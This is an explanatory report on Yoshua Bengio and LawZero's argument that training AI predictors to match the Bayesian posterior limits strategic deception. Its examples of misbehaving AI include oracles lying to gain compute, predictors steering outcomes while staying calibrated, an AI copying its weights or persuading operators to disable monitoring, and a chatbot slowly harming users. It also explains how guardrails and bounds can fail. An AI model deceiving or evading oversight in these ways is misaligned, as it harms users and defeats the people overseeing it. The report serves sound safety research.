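# Convergence to the Bayesian posterior as a limit on strategic deception by AI predictors

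## What the claim is and the ideas it needs

An AI system deceives, in the sense that concerns safety researchers, when it gives false or slanted answers because of what those answers will bring about. For example, it might rate a dangerous plan as safe so that people approve it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero have proposed one way to prevent this. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The proposal concerns predictors, which are systems that do nothing but answer questions with probabilities.

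The claim is that as training brings a predictor closer to the correct probabilities, it has less room to give answers that steer events. A fixed dataset and fixed starting assumptions determine one correct probability for every well-posed question. If training rewards the predictor only for matching those probabilities, any departure from them counts as error, even one that would serve a plan.

### How the claim developed

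Bengio began writing about this line of research in May 2023. In a more developed 2024 post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio asked whether enough computing power could yield a provably safe AI. The main worry was that an AI could be confident but wrong about harm. Ordinary training can settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit just as well, and the ignored ones may predict a catastrophe. Bengio proposed keeping the whole weighted set of explanations and rejecting any action that a plausible one predicts would be seriously harmful. "Convergent" in the title refers to the hope that risk estimates would tighten toward an exact upper bound as computing power grows.

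Later that year, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proved bounds of this sort for an ideal reasoner and listed how to correct for a trained network's mistakes as an open problem. Hidden goals became a central concern in February 2025, when *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out a design called Scientist AI. The paper argued that more computing power would bring such a system closer to a single well-defined answer, and contrasted this with evidence that language models become more prone to deception as their training scales up.

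*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the claim. It defines the target formally and adds an argument about predictors that have not yet reached it. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The announcement excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and the safety of larger agentic systems that contain the predictor.

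### Two theories and one question

Suppose someone asks a predictor whether a proposed action will cause harm. Two theories fit all the available data equally well, but one implies that the action will certainly cause harm and the other that it certainly will not.

A theory's prior is its probability before any data come in. Bengio and colleagues (2025) favour a prior in which each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its probability. If the two theories are equally long, each starts at 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability the theory gave to the data, and rescales the results to add up to one. Here the likelihoods are equal and cancel, so each theory stays at 0.5. The probability of harm is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by these resulting probabilities: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

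That number is the posterior probability of harm. In this report, "posterior" refers to both the weights on theories and the answers that follow from them. It is written P_n, where n is the number of items in the dataset. The posterior depends heavily on the prior. If the theory that predicts harm were ten bits longer than its rival, its prior would be 1,024 times smaller, and the posterior probability of harm would be about 0.001 on the same data.

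Suppose that the trained predictor, Q, answers 0.01 where the posterior is 0.5. This can happen without any deceptive intent. The 2025 paper points out that standard training methods do not favor either spreading belief over both theories or putting all of it on one. But the answer matters if a guardrail depends on it. A guardrail withholds an output when the predicted increase in the risk of harm passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and doing nothing carries no risk, the guardrail blocks the action at 0.5 and allows it at 0.01.

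Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that an answer gave to the actual outcome. For an answer of 0.01, the loss is 4.61 if harm occurs and 0.01 if it does not, which averages 2.31 when the two outcomes are equally likely. For an answer of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 either way. The mistake therefore adds about 1.61 to the expected loss. This difference is the KL divergence, which is the expected extra log loss, in units called nats, from using one distribution when another is correct. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the predictor in the example minimizes its expected loss only by answering 0.5.

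In the phrase "when another is correct", "correct" means matching the posterior. If training instead scored the answer against the event itself, and the action turned out to be harmless, an answer of 0.01 would score much better than 0.5. The claim therefore needs a training method that compares the predictor with the posterior, even on questions whose outcomes nobody has observed. The 2026 paper doesn't specify the loss, and requires only that it be zero at the posterior and nowhere else.

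### Amortized inference

With two theories, a person can compute the posterior by hand. A general-purpose predictor would have to average over every theory that people could write down in words, mathematics or computer code, and no computer can do that exactly. Older methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo approximate the average by drawing samples, and start over for each question. Amortized inference trains a neural network to output posterior probabilities or samples directly, so most of the computation happens during training and each answer takes little.

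The supply of human answers limits how accurate a network that imitates them can become. A network that approximates a posterior can train on synthetic cases that developers generate from the theories themselves, and the 2025 paper argues that only computing power then limits how closely it can match the posterior. The remaining gap between Q and P_n, called approximation error, comes from limited compute, training or model capacity.

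In the 2024 post, Bengio sorted such errors by type. A network may include a hypothesis that the data rule out, which mostly makes a guardrail too cautious. It may have the right hypotheses with slightly wrong weights, which further training and a margin of safety can handle. The serious error is a "missing mode", a hypothesis with high posterior probability to which the network gives almost none. The answer of 0.01 looks like this error, because the network gives almost no weight to the hypothesis that predicts harm. Sampling from the network does not reveal the gap, because the missing hypothesis almost never appears in the samples. Bengio proposed deliberately exploring unfamiliar hypotheses and checking that the network covers every theory already in the human literature.

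### Convergence to the posterior and convergence to the truth

"Convergence" in a Bayesian system can mean that the predictor approaches the posterior, which takes more compute, or that the posterior approaches the truth, which takes more data. The claim about deception rests on the first meaning. Bengio and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that more compute, not more data, brings the predictor closer to the posterior.

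For the approach to the truth, the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives sufficient conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The theories must form a countable set, and no two of them may make identical predictions about the observations. There is also realizability, the assumption that a correct hypothesis is in the model class and has positive prior weight. Under these conditions the posterior weight on the true theory tends to 1. (Without realizability, the weight gathers on whichever theories come closest to the truth in KL divergence.)

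The speed of convergence depends on how much the theories differ in their predictions about what people observe. Each observation raises the log-odds of the true theory over a rival, on average, by the KL divergence between their predictions. Suppose the true theory gives some test result a probability of 0.6 and the rival gives it 0.5. The divergence is about 0.02 nats, so 500 tests raise the log-odds by about 10 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 20,000. If the theories make the same predictions about every test, the divergence is zero and the odds stay the same.

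The two theories in the example are in that position, and the 2024 paper describes a case where it could arise. Under one theory, the variable labelled "harm" means that harm has occurred, and under the other it means that some instrument has recorded harm. While the instrument works, the data can't distinguish the theories, so their relative weights stay at their prior values. An action might do harm and also disable the instrument. With equal priors, a perfect predictor would then give harm a probability of 0.5, whether it had a thousand observations or a billion, even though the action is certain to do harm. With the ten-bit handicap on the correct theory, the probability would be 0.001, and a guardrail would allow the action. Q matches P_n exactly in both cases. The problem gets worse if the instrument does fail, because the dataset contains only what the instrument recorded, and the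 new entries count as evidence for the wrong theory.

Causal questions raise the same difficulty. Bengio noted in the 2024 post that several causal models can fit even infinite observational data when the data do not cover all possible interventions.

Compute can also be the bottleneck. The posterior probability of harm given the data may be 0.99 while an undertrained network still outputs 0.01. The proposal addresses this second failure. The 2026 paper says its theorems do not settle the separate question of whether the dataset holds enough information for the posterior to recognize the relevant hazards.

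Its use of the word "honest" follows from this. There, a predictor is honest if its answers depend on the prior, the model class and the data, and not on any preference about what those answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be badly wrong. The perfect predictor that answers 0.001 about a disastrous action is honest in this sense, but most people would want more than that from an adviser.

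### Strategic deviation and ordinary error

A strategic deviation is a pattern of departures from the posterior that together make some outcome more likely, as opposed to unconnected mistakes. A single answer of 0.01 where the posterior is 0.5 could be part of such a pattern or an isolated mistake. For example, a harmful project might need a guardrail's approval at fifty steps, with a posterior probability of harm of 0.5 at each. One predictor errs on a few of the steps, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and makes similar mistakes about the weather and the price of copper. The guardrail stops the project early. Another predictor matches the posterior on nearly all other questions but answers 0.01 at all fifty steps, so the project goes ahead.

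The definition concerns the effect of the pattern, whatever caused it. The fifty low answers could come from a goal-seeking process that had formed inside the network, from one missing hypothesis on which all fifty questions depend, or, in principle, from chance. The 2026 paper takes the same approach. It argues that intention is hard to establish but leaves a statistical trace, because the system reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. A drawback of this approach is that the definition excludes an isolated blunder, however much damage it does.

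Besides penalizing departures from the posterior, the 2026 paper requires consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Developers who kept whichever version of a predictor led to the happiest customers would break this rule, even if they trained every version on log loss alone. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers, since those are facts about the world like any others.

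### Four kinds of guarantee

Much of the disagreement about the claim is over what a theorem guarantees, and "the predictor converges to the posterior" can describe guarantees of very different strength.

A guarantee in the limit describes what happens as a resource grows without bound. In the example, it means that for any tolerance, however small, some amount of training brings Q's answer within that tolerance of 0.5 and keeps it there. The guarantee doesn't specify how much training is needed, so a developer learns little from it about the network at hand. The 2026 paper includes a fallback result of this type, in which the risk from the guarded predictor approaches the risk from a guarded version of the posterior as compute grows. One must then assume that the guarded posterior is safe enough over a whole deployment, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable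 risk.

Guarantees on average over queries concern the share of questions the predictor gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues count a failure when Q is very close to 0 or 1 and the posterior is not. At one setting of their definition, an answer below 0.05 is a failure if the posterior is above 0.1, so an answer of 0.01 is a failure when the posterior is 0.5. They show that if Q converges to P_n across deployment queries, the share of such failures among those queries tends to zero. But even a tiny share of failures can include the queries where an error does the most harm. If the question about the harmful action makes up one query in a million, a wrong answer to it changes the failure rate by only one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries.

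A cumulative guarantee covers a whole sequence of observations. If the prior on the true theory is 0.5, the exact posterior's predictions give any sequence at least half the probability that the true theory gives it. Their total log loss therefore never exceeds the true theory's by more than ln 2 (0.69 nats), however long the sequence runs. The 2024 paper proves a related bound that does not need independent observations: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight on the truth never falls below δ times its prior. With the same prior and δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the weight never falls below 0.005. Both bounds are for the exact posterior and apply to a trained network only up to its approximation error. The bound on total loss also covers only what is observed, so it leaves out harm that no instrument records.

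Finally, a guarantee can hold over training runs. The network's initial weights and the order of the examples are random, so the same training procedure can yield different predictors. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that a run yields a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm, under the posterior, above a set limit. Unlike a guarantee in the limit, the bound applies at every step of training. It still allows a predictor that fails on every query that matters, provided that few runs produce one. Serving the chosen predictor to a million users does not spread that risk, because every copy comes from the same run.

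## The case that a fully trained predictor has no room for strategy

A person who makes a forecast forms a belief and then decides what to say, and strategy enters at the second step. For example, a doctor may believe that a treatment has a 30% chance of working but tell the patient 60% to keep their spirits up. LawZero wants an AI that makes honest predictions "without pursuing goals of its own", and it argues that a fully trained predictor does not make a separate decision about what to say.

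Training lowers an objective, J, that is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question in a fixed family. If J reaches zero, the posterior determines the predictor's answers to all of those questions, leaving no room to vary them strategically. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat the posterior as the standard of honesty because it "has no separate reporting policy or downstream objective".

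The minimum is unique only if the objective gives some weight to every question in the family. Otherwise the predictor could answer an unweighted question in any way without increasing the objective. The premise of each question must also have a positive probability. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and an impossible premise makes the division zero by zero. Any answer to "Will the bridge hold, given that it opened and never opened?" would fit equally well, and the predictor could choose among the answers strategically. Developers would have to reject such questions.

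### Training on past data

Bengio put the case in plainer terms in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems. He compared an honest predictor to a good climate simulation: "it doesn't care if the answer makes us do something stupid." Bengio said earlier work on AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions, assumed that developers would reward an oracle for being right in the future. Such an oracle could gain by lying today, because a false answer might persuade people to give it more computing power or to make the world simpler to predict, which in the extreme case would mean a world without people.

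A false answer could greatly reduce total log loss if it made later questions easier to predict. In the earlier example, the average loss is 0.69 nats for an honest answer of 0.5 and 2.31 for a false answer of 0.01. Suppose that 1,000 questions follow, each as hard as a coin flip. After an honest answer, the total loss is about 694 nats. If the false answer leads people into habits so regular that the loss on each later question is only 0.1, the total falls to about 102. Training that adds up future losses would therefore favour the false answer. Training on a fixed dataset leaves the later questions out of the sum, so the false answer only increases the loss, by 1.61 nats.

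This is why Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training. It bars rewards for predicted effects as well as actual ones, because a capable predictor can foresee its own influence. In his talk on the design, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) excluded both actual and anticipated feedback, since training on imagined future errors would favour the same slanted answers.

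The rule covers one training run at a time. If people record what a deployed prediction caused, developers may add that record to the next predictor's training data. One predictor's answers can therefore shape the posterior that the next one learns, although no training signal rewards the first predictor for this.

### Shuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry to define what it means for a predictor to have no preference between outcomes. Suppose a fair coin, tossed after training ends, will decide whether a northern or a southern port wins a contract. The symmetry swaps each possible world in which the north wins with a world that has the same past but in which the south wins. Because the coin is fair, the two worlds in each pair have the same prior probability, so the swap doesn't change the prior.

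In the paper, a consequence shuffle is any such rearrangement that preserves the prior and does not change the past. If σ is a shuffle, σx and σy are the statements x and y after it is applied. A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle σ and every question that the family can express. In the example, a predictor that gives each port 0.5 meets this condition, but one that gives the north 0.6 and the south 0.4 does not.

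The posterior always passes, and the proof is short. By definition,

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy and σx and D_n) / P_0(σx and D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n the dataset. The data lie in the past, so the shuffle leaves D_n unchanged. The top of the fraction is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of "y and x and D_n", and the bottom is that of the shuffled version of "x and D_n". Shuffles preserve prior probabilities, so both can be unshuffled without changing their values. What remains is P_0(y and x and D_n) / P_0(x and D_n), which is P_n(y | x).

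This proof works for any prior, including a bad one. If someone built a prior that gave the north 0.6, the swap would not preserve it and so would not count as a shuffle, and a posterior that answered 0.6 would pass. The paper acknowledges this by describing the property as neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". It separately assumes that the prior is neutral, for example because it favours short descriptions, and that nobody chose the data to bring about some effect. Passing also does not imply accuracy, since a predictor that answers 0.3 to everything passes too.

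The test also does not apply where the past settles an outcome or makes it more likely than the alternatives. The paper warns that, outside simple cases, a shuffle must preserve the logic of the whole world and cannot just swap an event with its opposite. An AI escaping its operators, for example, has no obvious counterpart that is equally likely. The result about the posterior is therefore weaker for real harms than the word "invariant" suggests.

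A half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly fail the test. The paper therefore requires invariance of the objective and the training updates, but not of every predictor produced during training. When two predictors are equally accurate, an invariant objective can't favour one on the grounds that its answers bring the contract north. If it did, exchanging north and south throughout would reverse the preference, but under an invariant objective the exchange changes no scores. Exactly how this formal condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences is still an open question. The paper also acknowledges that the condition is hard to verify from a predictor's behaviour.

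### A random walk that follows its forecast

The paper's main example of invariance is a case where accuracy alone can't prevent steering. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the predictor gives the probability that the marker will move up. If the answer is between 0.25 and 0.75, the marker then moves up with exactly that probability, so any answer in that range is accurate.

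A predictor could use this to hold the marker near 5. It would answer 0.75 when the marker is below 5, 0.25 when it is above 5 and 0.5 when it is at 5. In the long run the marker would spend about 78% of its time within one step of 5, and the predictor would be perfectly calibrated.

Consequence-invariance rules out this strategy. The relevant shuffle mirrors the process by flipping the random bits behind every step and replacing each released answer q with 1 − q, so that up becomes down. This preserves the prior only because the example treats all released answers as equally likely beforehand. An invariant predictor's answers at any position and its mirror image must therefore add up to 1, so its answer at 0 must be 0.5. The table applies this to three ways of steering.

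| Marker's position | Steer to 5 | Steer to 0 | Steer to the nearer of 5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Consequence-invariant? | No | Yes | Yes |

As Bengio and colleagues point out, the test gives no protection against a predictor that holds the marker at 0, because the mirror leaves 0 where it is (middle column). By the same rule, an invariant predictor may pull towards 5 on one side if it pulls equally towards −5 on the other (last column). If the danger lay five steps from the start in either direction, an invariant predictor could drive the marker into it.

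A second version has more symmetry and therefore gives more protection. The marker moves around a circle, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting point. Every rotation of the circle is a shuffle, so an invariant predictor must give the same answer at every position. It can make the marker drift around the circle but can't steer it to a particular place. The protection in a real deployment would depend on how many such symmetries apply to the harm in question, which the paper doesn't analyse.

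### Predictions that change what they predict

The random walk is an extreme form of a familiar problem. A predictor with several correct answers available can choose among them strategically and still have zero error. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gave the example of an AI that people trust so much that they vote for whichever candidate it names as the likely winner. The AI could name either candidate and be right.

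Bengio and colleagues remove the ambiguity by putting the released answer into the question. The predictor estimates the candidate's chance of winning if the system announces 0.3, then if it announces 0.7, and so on. Each question has one posterior answer. The predictor treats the announcement as an intervention, as though someone had typed in the number. Ordinarily, learning that a well-informed system said 0.7 would be evidence that the candidate was already strong. An intervention carries no such evidence, so it changes only the predictor's beliefs about what happens afterward.

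Suppose a predictor announces a candidate's probability of winning. If the announcement is below 0.5, supporters stay at home and the candidate wins with probability 0.3. Otherwise, the candidate wins with probability 0.7. Announcements of 0.3 and 0.7 are then both consistent, meaning that each is still correct once people have heard it. If supporters instead grow complacent at good news, the probabilities reverse and no announcement is consistent. The closest is 0.5, which misses by 0.2 because the candidate then wins with probability 0.3.

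The scaffold, not the predictor, chooses among these numbers. It is the ordinary code that calls the predictor and decides what to release. The paper requires it to use explicit, audited criteria, such as picking the consistent answer with the lower predicted risk of harm, or the answer closest to being consistent when none is.

The scaffold can therefore still steer the outcome, but it does so through code that people can read. In the random walk, every answer from 0.25 to 0.75 is consistent at every step, and the scaffold's rule alone determines where the marker goes. Under this argument, the predictor does not make that choice. Whether the outcome is good depends on who writes the rule and how well they check it.

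### Marking claims as claims

A unique training target helps prevent strategic deception only if the target is about the world. A language model trained on raw text also has a well-defined target, the probability that a person would write each next word. People write flattery, threats and lies, so a model that matched this target perfectly would write them as people do. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this imitation is one way current models pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

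In the design by Bengio and colleagues, developers first sort the training data, a step called contextualization. They enter measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. They enter nearly everything else as a record that someone made a claim, with the source, place and date. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ included the claim in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but would not state the claim itself as fact.

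Suppose a company announces that its reactor is safe. The prior probability that the reactor is safe is 0.5, and the company would make the announcement with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.9 if it were not. The overall probability of the announcement is therefore 0.925, which is the number a text predictor would learn. The probability that the reactor is safe, given the announcement, is only 0.51, because the company would be almost as likely to say so if it were unsafe. If an independent inspector also calls the reactor safe, and would do so with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.1 if it were not, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.91. The company's motives help explain the data, but the predictor doesn't need to share them.

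Verified facts are scarce outside mathematics, computing and some of the sciences, so whenever the predictor has to explain why someone claimed X, the design makes it assign a probability to X itself. In the interview, Bengio said that developers could not train such a predictor without any verified facts. The predictor needs these facts to learn the form of a factual statement, which it must then apply to psychology or politics, where few verified facts exist.

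The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine that transfer working well or failing. Bengio expected a failure to show up as probabilities far from 0 and 1, which a guardrail can handle safely. But when a listener at the 2025 talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio had named a less visible failure, in which the meaning of the factual statements drifts. If "X is true" came to mean "experts would endorse X", the predictor could match the posterior for that statement exactly, answer with full confidence, and mislead everyone who read it in the ordinary sense.

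Bengio and colleagues argue that drift is unlikely, because a wrong meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations and measurements of the same thing. They treat this as a premise to test and do not prove it. They also state what the sorting step must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The formal case also requires training from scratch, and Bengio acknowledged in the interview that fine-tuning an existing language model would lose the guarantee.

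### When confident answers are trustworthy

The worst error a guardrail can make is a confident one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor epistemically cautious if such errors become vanishingly rare among the questions it receives in use. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, they say the predictor fails on a question if it answers below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ.

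When the posterior is 0.9, an answer of 0.06 counts as a failure at ρ = 0.2 but not at ρ = 0.1. Full caution therefore requires failures to vanish at every level of ρ.

In every failure, the predictor and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2. Suppose that, as training continues, this difference stays within some bound on all but a small share of questions, and that both the bound and the share shrink to zero. Once the bound is below ρ/2, every failure falls within that share, so the share of questions that produce failures also shrinks to zero.

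The argument depends almost entirely on Assumption 4.13 in the paper, that the predictor converges to the posterior across the questions that arise in deployment. The proposition gives no argument for this assumption, and the requirement on J doesn't imply it. J defines the target of training, but training can stall before reaching it, and a low average loss can hide large errors on questions that are rare in training but common in deployment.

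The assumption is weakest when something selects questions because the predictor gets them wrong. An AI agent trained on which of its proposals passed the guardrail would select questions this way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" because every neural network makes errors. He proposed training the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that developers can keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail is unsure. The 2026 paper excludes adversarial questions from its scope.

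If the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the predictor's confident answers. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said that people could trust those answers in the limit, but that a predictor might still answer "unknown" when it could work out the answer. The definition doesn't count this kind of withholding as a failure.

Questions about future harm rarely have answers near 0 or 1, but once the prior and data are fixed, it is a mathematical fact whether the posterior probability of harm is below 0.05. If the predictor's error is at most 0.02, a predicted probability below 0.03 means the true posterior is below 0.05. The guardrail therefore needs a reliable measurement of the error, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

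### The limit result

The fallback result, in Appendix A of the 2026 paper, applies the same premise to a whole deployment. If the guarded posterior's added risk of harm compared with never answering is within a set limit, then the guarded predictor's added risk tends to a value within that limit.

A result about the predictor does not automatically hold for its guarded version. A guardrail either releases an answer or withholds it, so a tiny error can flip the decision when the posterior's risk estimate lies exactly on the threshold. A slightly stricter threshold for the trained predictor would prevent most such cases.

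Errors on rare questions matter more when a predictor answers many questions. If one answer in a million is badly wrong, a deployment that handles 100 million questions will produce about 100 bad answers. For a deployment of fixed length, more training eventually brings the expected number of bad answers below any chosen figure.

The assumption about the guarded posterior is also substantial, because a guardrail checks each answer separately and can miss risk that builds up across answers. Suppose it allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01, and 1,000 answers each come close to that limit. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by about 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The chance of harm could then go from one in a million to about 2%. All 1,000 answers could pass the guardrail even if the posterior were exact and the predictor had no harmful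 intent. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

The guarantee in Appendix A doesn't depend on any estimate of how common dangerous predictors are, and it is meant for readers who reject the assumptions behind the paper's main theorem. But it holds only in the limit, so it gives no bound for a predictor that still has some error when training stops.

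## The case that dangerous predictors are rare throughout training

Developers stop training at some finite point, so they also need a guarantee for unfinished predictors. A predictor could estimate a hazard wrongly for its first billion training steps and still converge to the posterior. The middle of training is the most worrying part, because it may produce networks that are accurate enough for people to rely on but that underestimate the harm their answers will do. At the start, a network's answers are too poor to help anyone cause harm, and at the end it is as safe as the guarded posterior.

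The earlier version of the argument, in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), relied on consequence-blind training updates and a training target free of goals. These properties describe the direction in which training pushes a predictor, but they don't bound the probability that a half-trained predictor is dangerous. Theorem 5.26, the main safety result of the 2026 paper, bounds that probability at every step of training.

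### What counts as dangerous

The predictor answers a user's question and also estimates, for its guardrail, how likely that answer is to lead to harm. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

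Developers choose the harmful event, H, in advance. One of the paper's examples is a system escaping oversight by copying its weights to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. With A_safe = 1, deployment may multiply the odds of H by up to about 2.7. If the risk is one in a million without any answers and one in 100,000 with them, the log-odds rise by 2.3, so the predictor is dangerous.

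Both of these probabilities come from the posterior, so a predictor can count as safe even if it leads people into a hazard that the data give no hint of. A predictor can also count as dangerous because of a harm that would never have happened. The theorem therefore limits real harm only to the extent that the posterior is right about what causes it.

### Comparing predictors with equal loss

Showing that dangerous predictors are rare among untrained networks doesn't show that they stay rare during training. Networks that can translate French are extremely rare among those with random weights, yet training reliably produces them. If causing harm takes competence, training might likewise make dangerous predictors common by making predictors competent.

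Bengio and colleagues therefore compare predictors that are about equally accurate. They divide the range of training loss into narrow intervals of equal width. A loss band is the set of predictors whose loss falls within one interval, so its members all disagree with the posterior by about the same total amount. Two numbers then describe how common danger is:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialization, when the weights are still random.
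- **C_bad** limits how far training can raise that fraction. At every step and in every band, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times what it was in the same band at initialization.

The theorem states that, at any training step t,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The invented figures below show how this works with three bands. The two middle columns give the number of dangerous predictors per 100 million in each band.

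| Loss band | At initialization | At step t | Share of runs in this band at step t |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| Middle | 100 | 500 | 30% |
| Low | 1 | 20 | 60% |

The overall rate at step t is an average over the bands, weighted by the last column: 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 500 + 0.6 × 20 = 164 per 100 million. R_shell is 100 per 100 million, from the middle band. Training raised the rate most in the low band, by a factor of 20, so C_bad is 20 if no other step has a larger factor. The bound is then 2,000 per 100 million, about 12 times the actual rate, because it combines the largest starting fraction from one band with the largest increase from another.

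The general proof follows the same steps. Write A for the set of dangerous predictors, ν_t for the distribution of predictors at step t, and ν_0 for the distribution at initialization. Splitting the probability by band gives

ν_t(A) = Σ ν_t(B) × ν_t(A | B),

where the sum runs over all bands B. By the definition of C_bad, each ν_t(A | B) is at most C_bad × ν_0(A | B), and by the definition of R_shell, each ν_0(A | B) is at most R_shell. The weights ν_t(B) add up to 1, so the whole sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

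Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is "algebraic" once one grants the condition on C_bad. That condition only requires C_bad to be finite, which is not enough to make the bound useful. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at initialization and training can raise the fraction a billionfold, the bound is 1. The safety case therefore depends on how small the initial fraction is and how much training can raise it, and the paper doesn't calculate either number for a real system.

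Like the limit result, this argument holds only if the guarded posterior itself stays within A_safe. If it were well over that threshold, most predictors in the lowest bands would be too, and R_shell would be close to 1.

### What the probability covers

The probability in the theorem is over training runs, not questions. The theorem supports the claim that few runs will produce a dangerous predictor if C_bad × R_shell is small. This is weaker than the claim in LawZero's post that its training "does not produce a schemer".

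The bound applies to each step separately, so the chance that a run produces a dangerous predictor at some point can be higher. With a bound of one in a billion at each step, a run of a million steps could have up to a one in a thousand chance of producing one. Developers who save many versions and release the one with the lowest loss can't simply apply the single-step bound to that version, because they didn't fix the step in advance.

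In the interview with 80,000 Hours, before the paper came out, Bengio explained the guarantee by comparison with an untrained network. The system, he said, would be protected against anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck, and he asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" The theorem is less reassuring, because it compares a trained predictor with random networks that happen to have the same loss. A random network that matched the posterior as closely as a fully trained one would contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry and psychology, and could do far more harm than a typical random network.

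Fine-tuning an existing language model also loses the guarantee, partly because of the starting distribution. If every run starts from the same saved weights, the initial distribution contains only one predictor. The theorem requires that training never reach a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start, so the first update would break this condition. Developers could add random noise to the saved weights, but R_shell would then describe variants of a model that might already have learned to mislead people.

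### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument that R_shell is small applies to harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. To cause such a harm, a predictor must underestimate risk on many questions, or by a very large amount, while staying accurate enough on other questions that people keep using it. If it errs on nearly everything, its loss rises and it falls into a different band. Within a band, a predictor could concentrate its errors on many different sets of questions, and few of these patterns of error would support the same harmful plan.

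Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually over a long period, and the guardrail would have to misjudge each harmful turn as safe. In their example, there are 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, so the guardrail would have to make 10,000 misjudgements. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

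The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and the 1% figure is meant as an illustration. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors arise. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 misjudgements, that fraction could be as high as 1%.

Several features of the design are meant to make dangerous patterns harder to sustain. The predictor has no memory between questions, so it can't track a plan's progress unless the question includes that information. The training objective must give a minimum share of its weight to the guardrail's questions about harm, so errors on them increase the loss. The predictor can also reason through intermediate statements, each with its own probability, and the objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities. A false conclusion that an action is safe would then require further errors in the reasoning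 behind it.

The theorem, like the definition of strategic deviation, doesn't depend on what causes these errors. The argument is therefore meant to work without a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents. A network might hold information that it can't put into words, but it would still have to produce the pattern of errors to cause the harm, and R_shell already counts every predictor that does.

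### Why training might not favour them

Even if dangerous predictors are rare in a band at initialization, training might lead to them more often than to equally accurate safe ones. Optimizers reach some solutions far more often than others with the same loss. If the more frequently reached solutions happened to be dangerous, C_bad could be very large.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training would favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. Because training is consequence-invariant, the training signal does not directly distinguish dangerous predictors from others. A coincidence could still arise through something that does affect the optimizer, such as the steepness of the loss around a particular solution.

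Noise in training might make such accidents less likely by spreading runs across more of each band. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio named noise injection as one of the training properties that would deliver the guarantee. The paper lists noise only as something that may help, and leaves its effect on C_bad to future theoretical and experimental work.

### A separate bound for each band

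Appendix B of the paper breaks the bound into four parts and applies them to one band at a time. For a single band, leaving out the labels that identify it, the probability that a trained predictor in the band is dangerous is at most

exp[K(t) + K_μ + ln N − dΨ].

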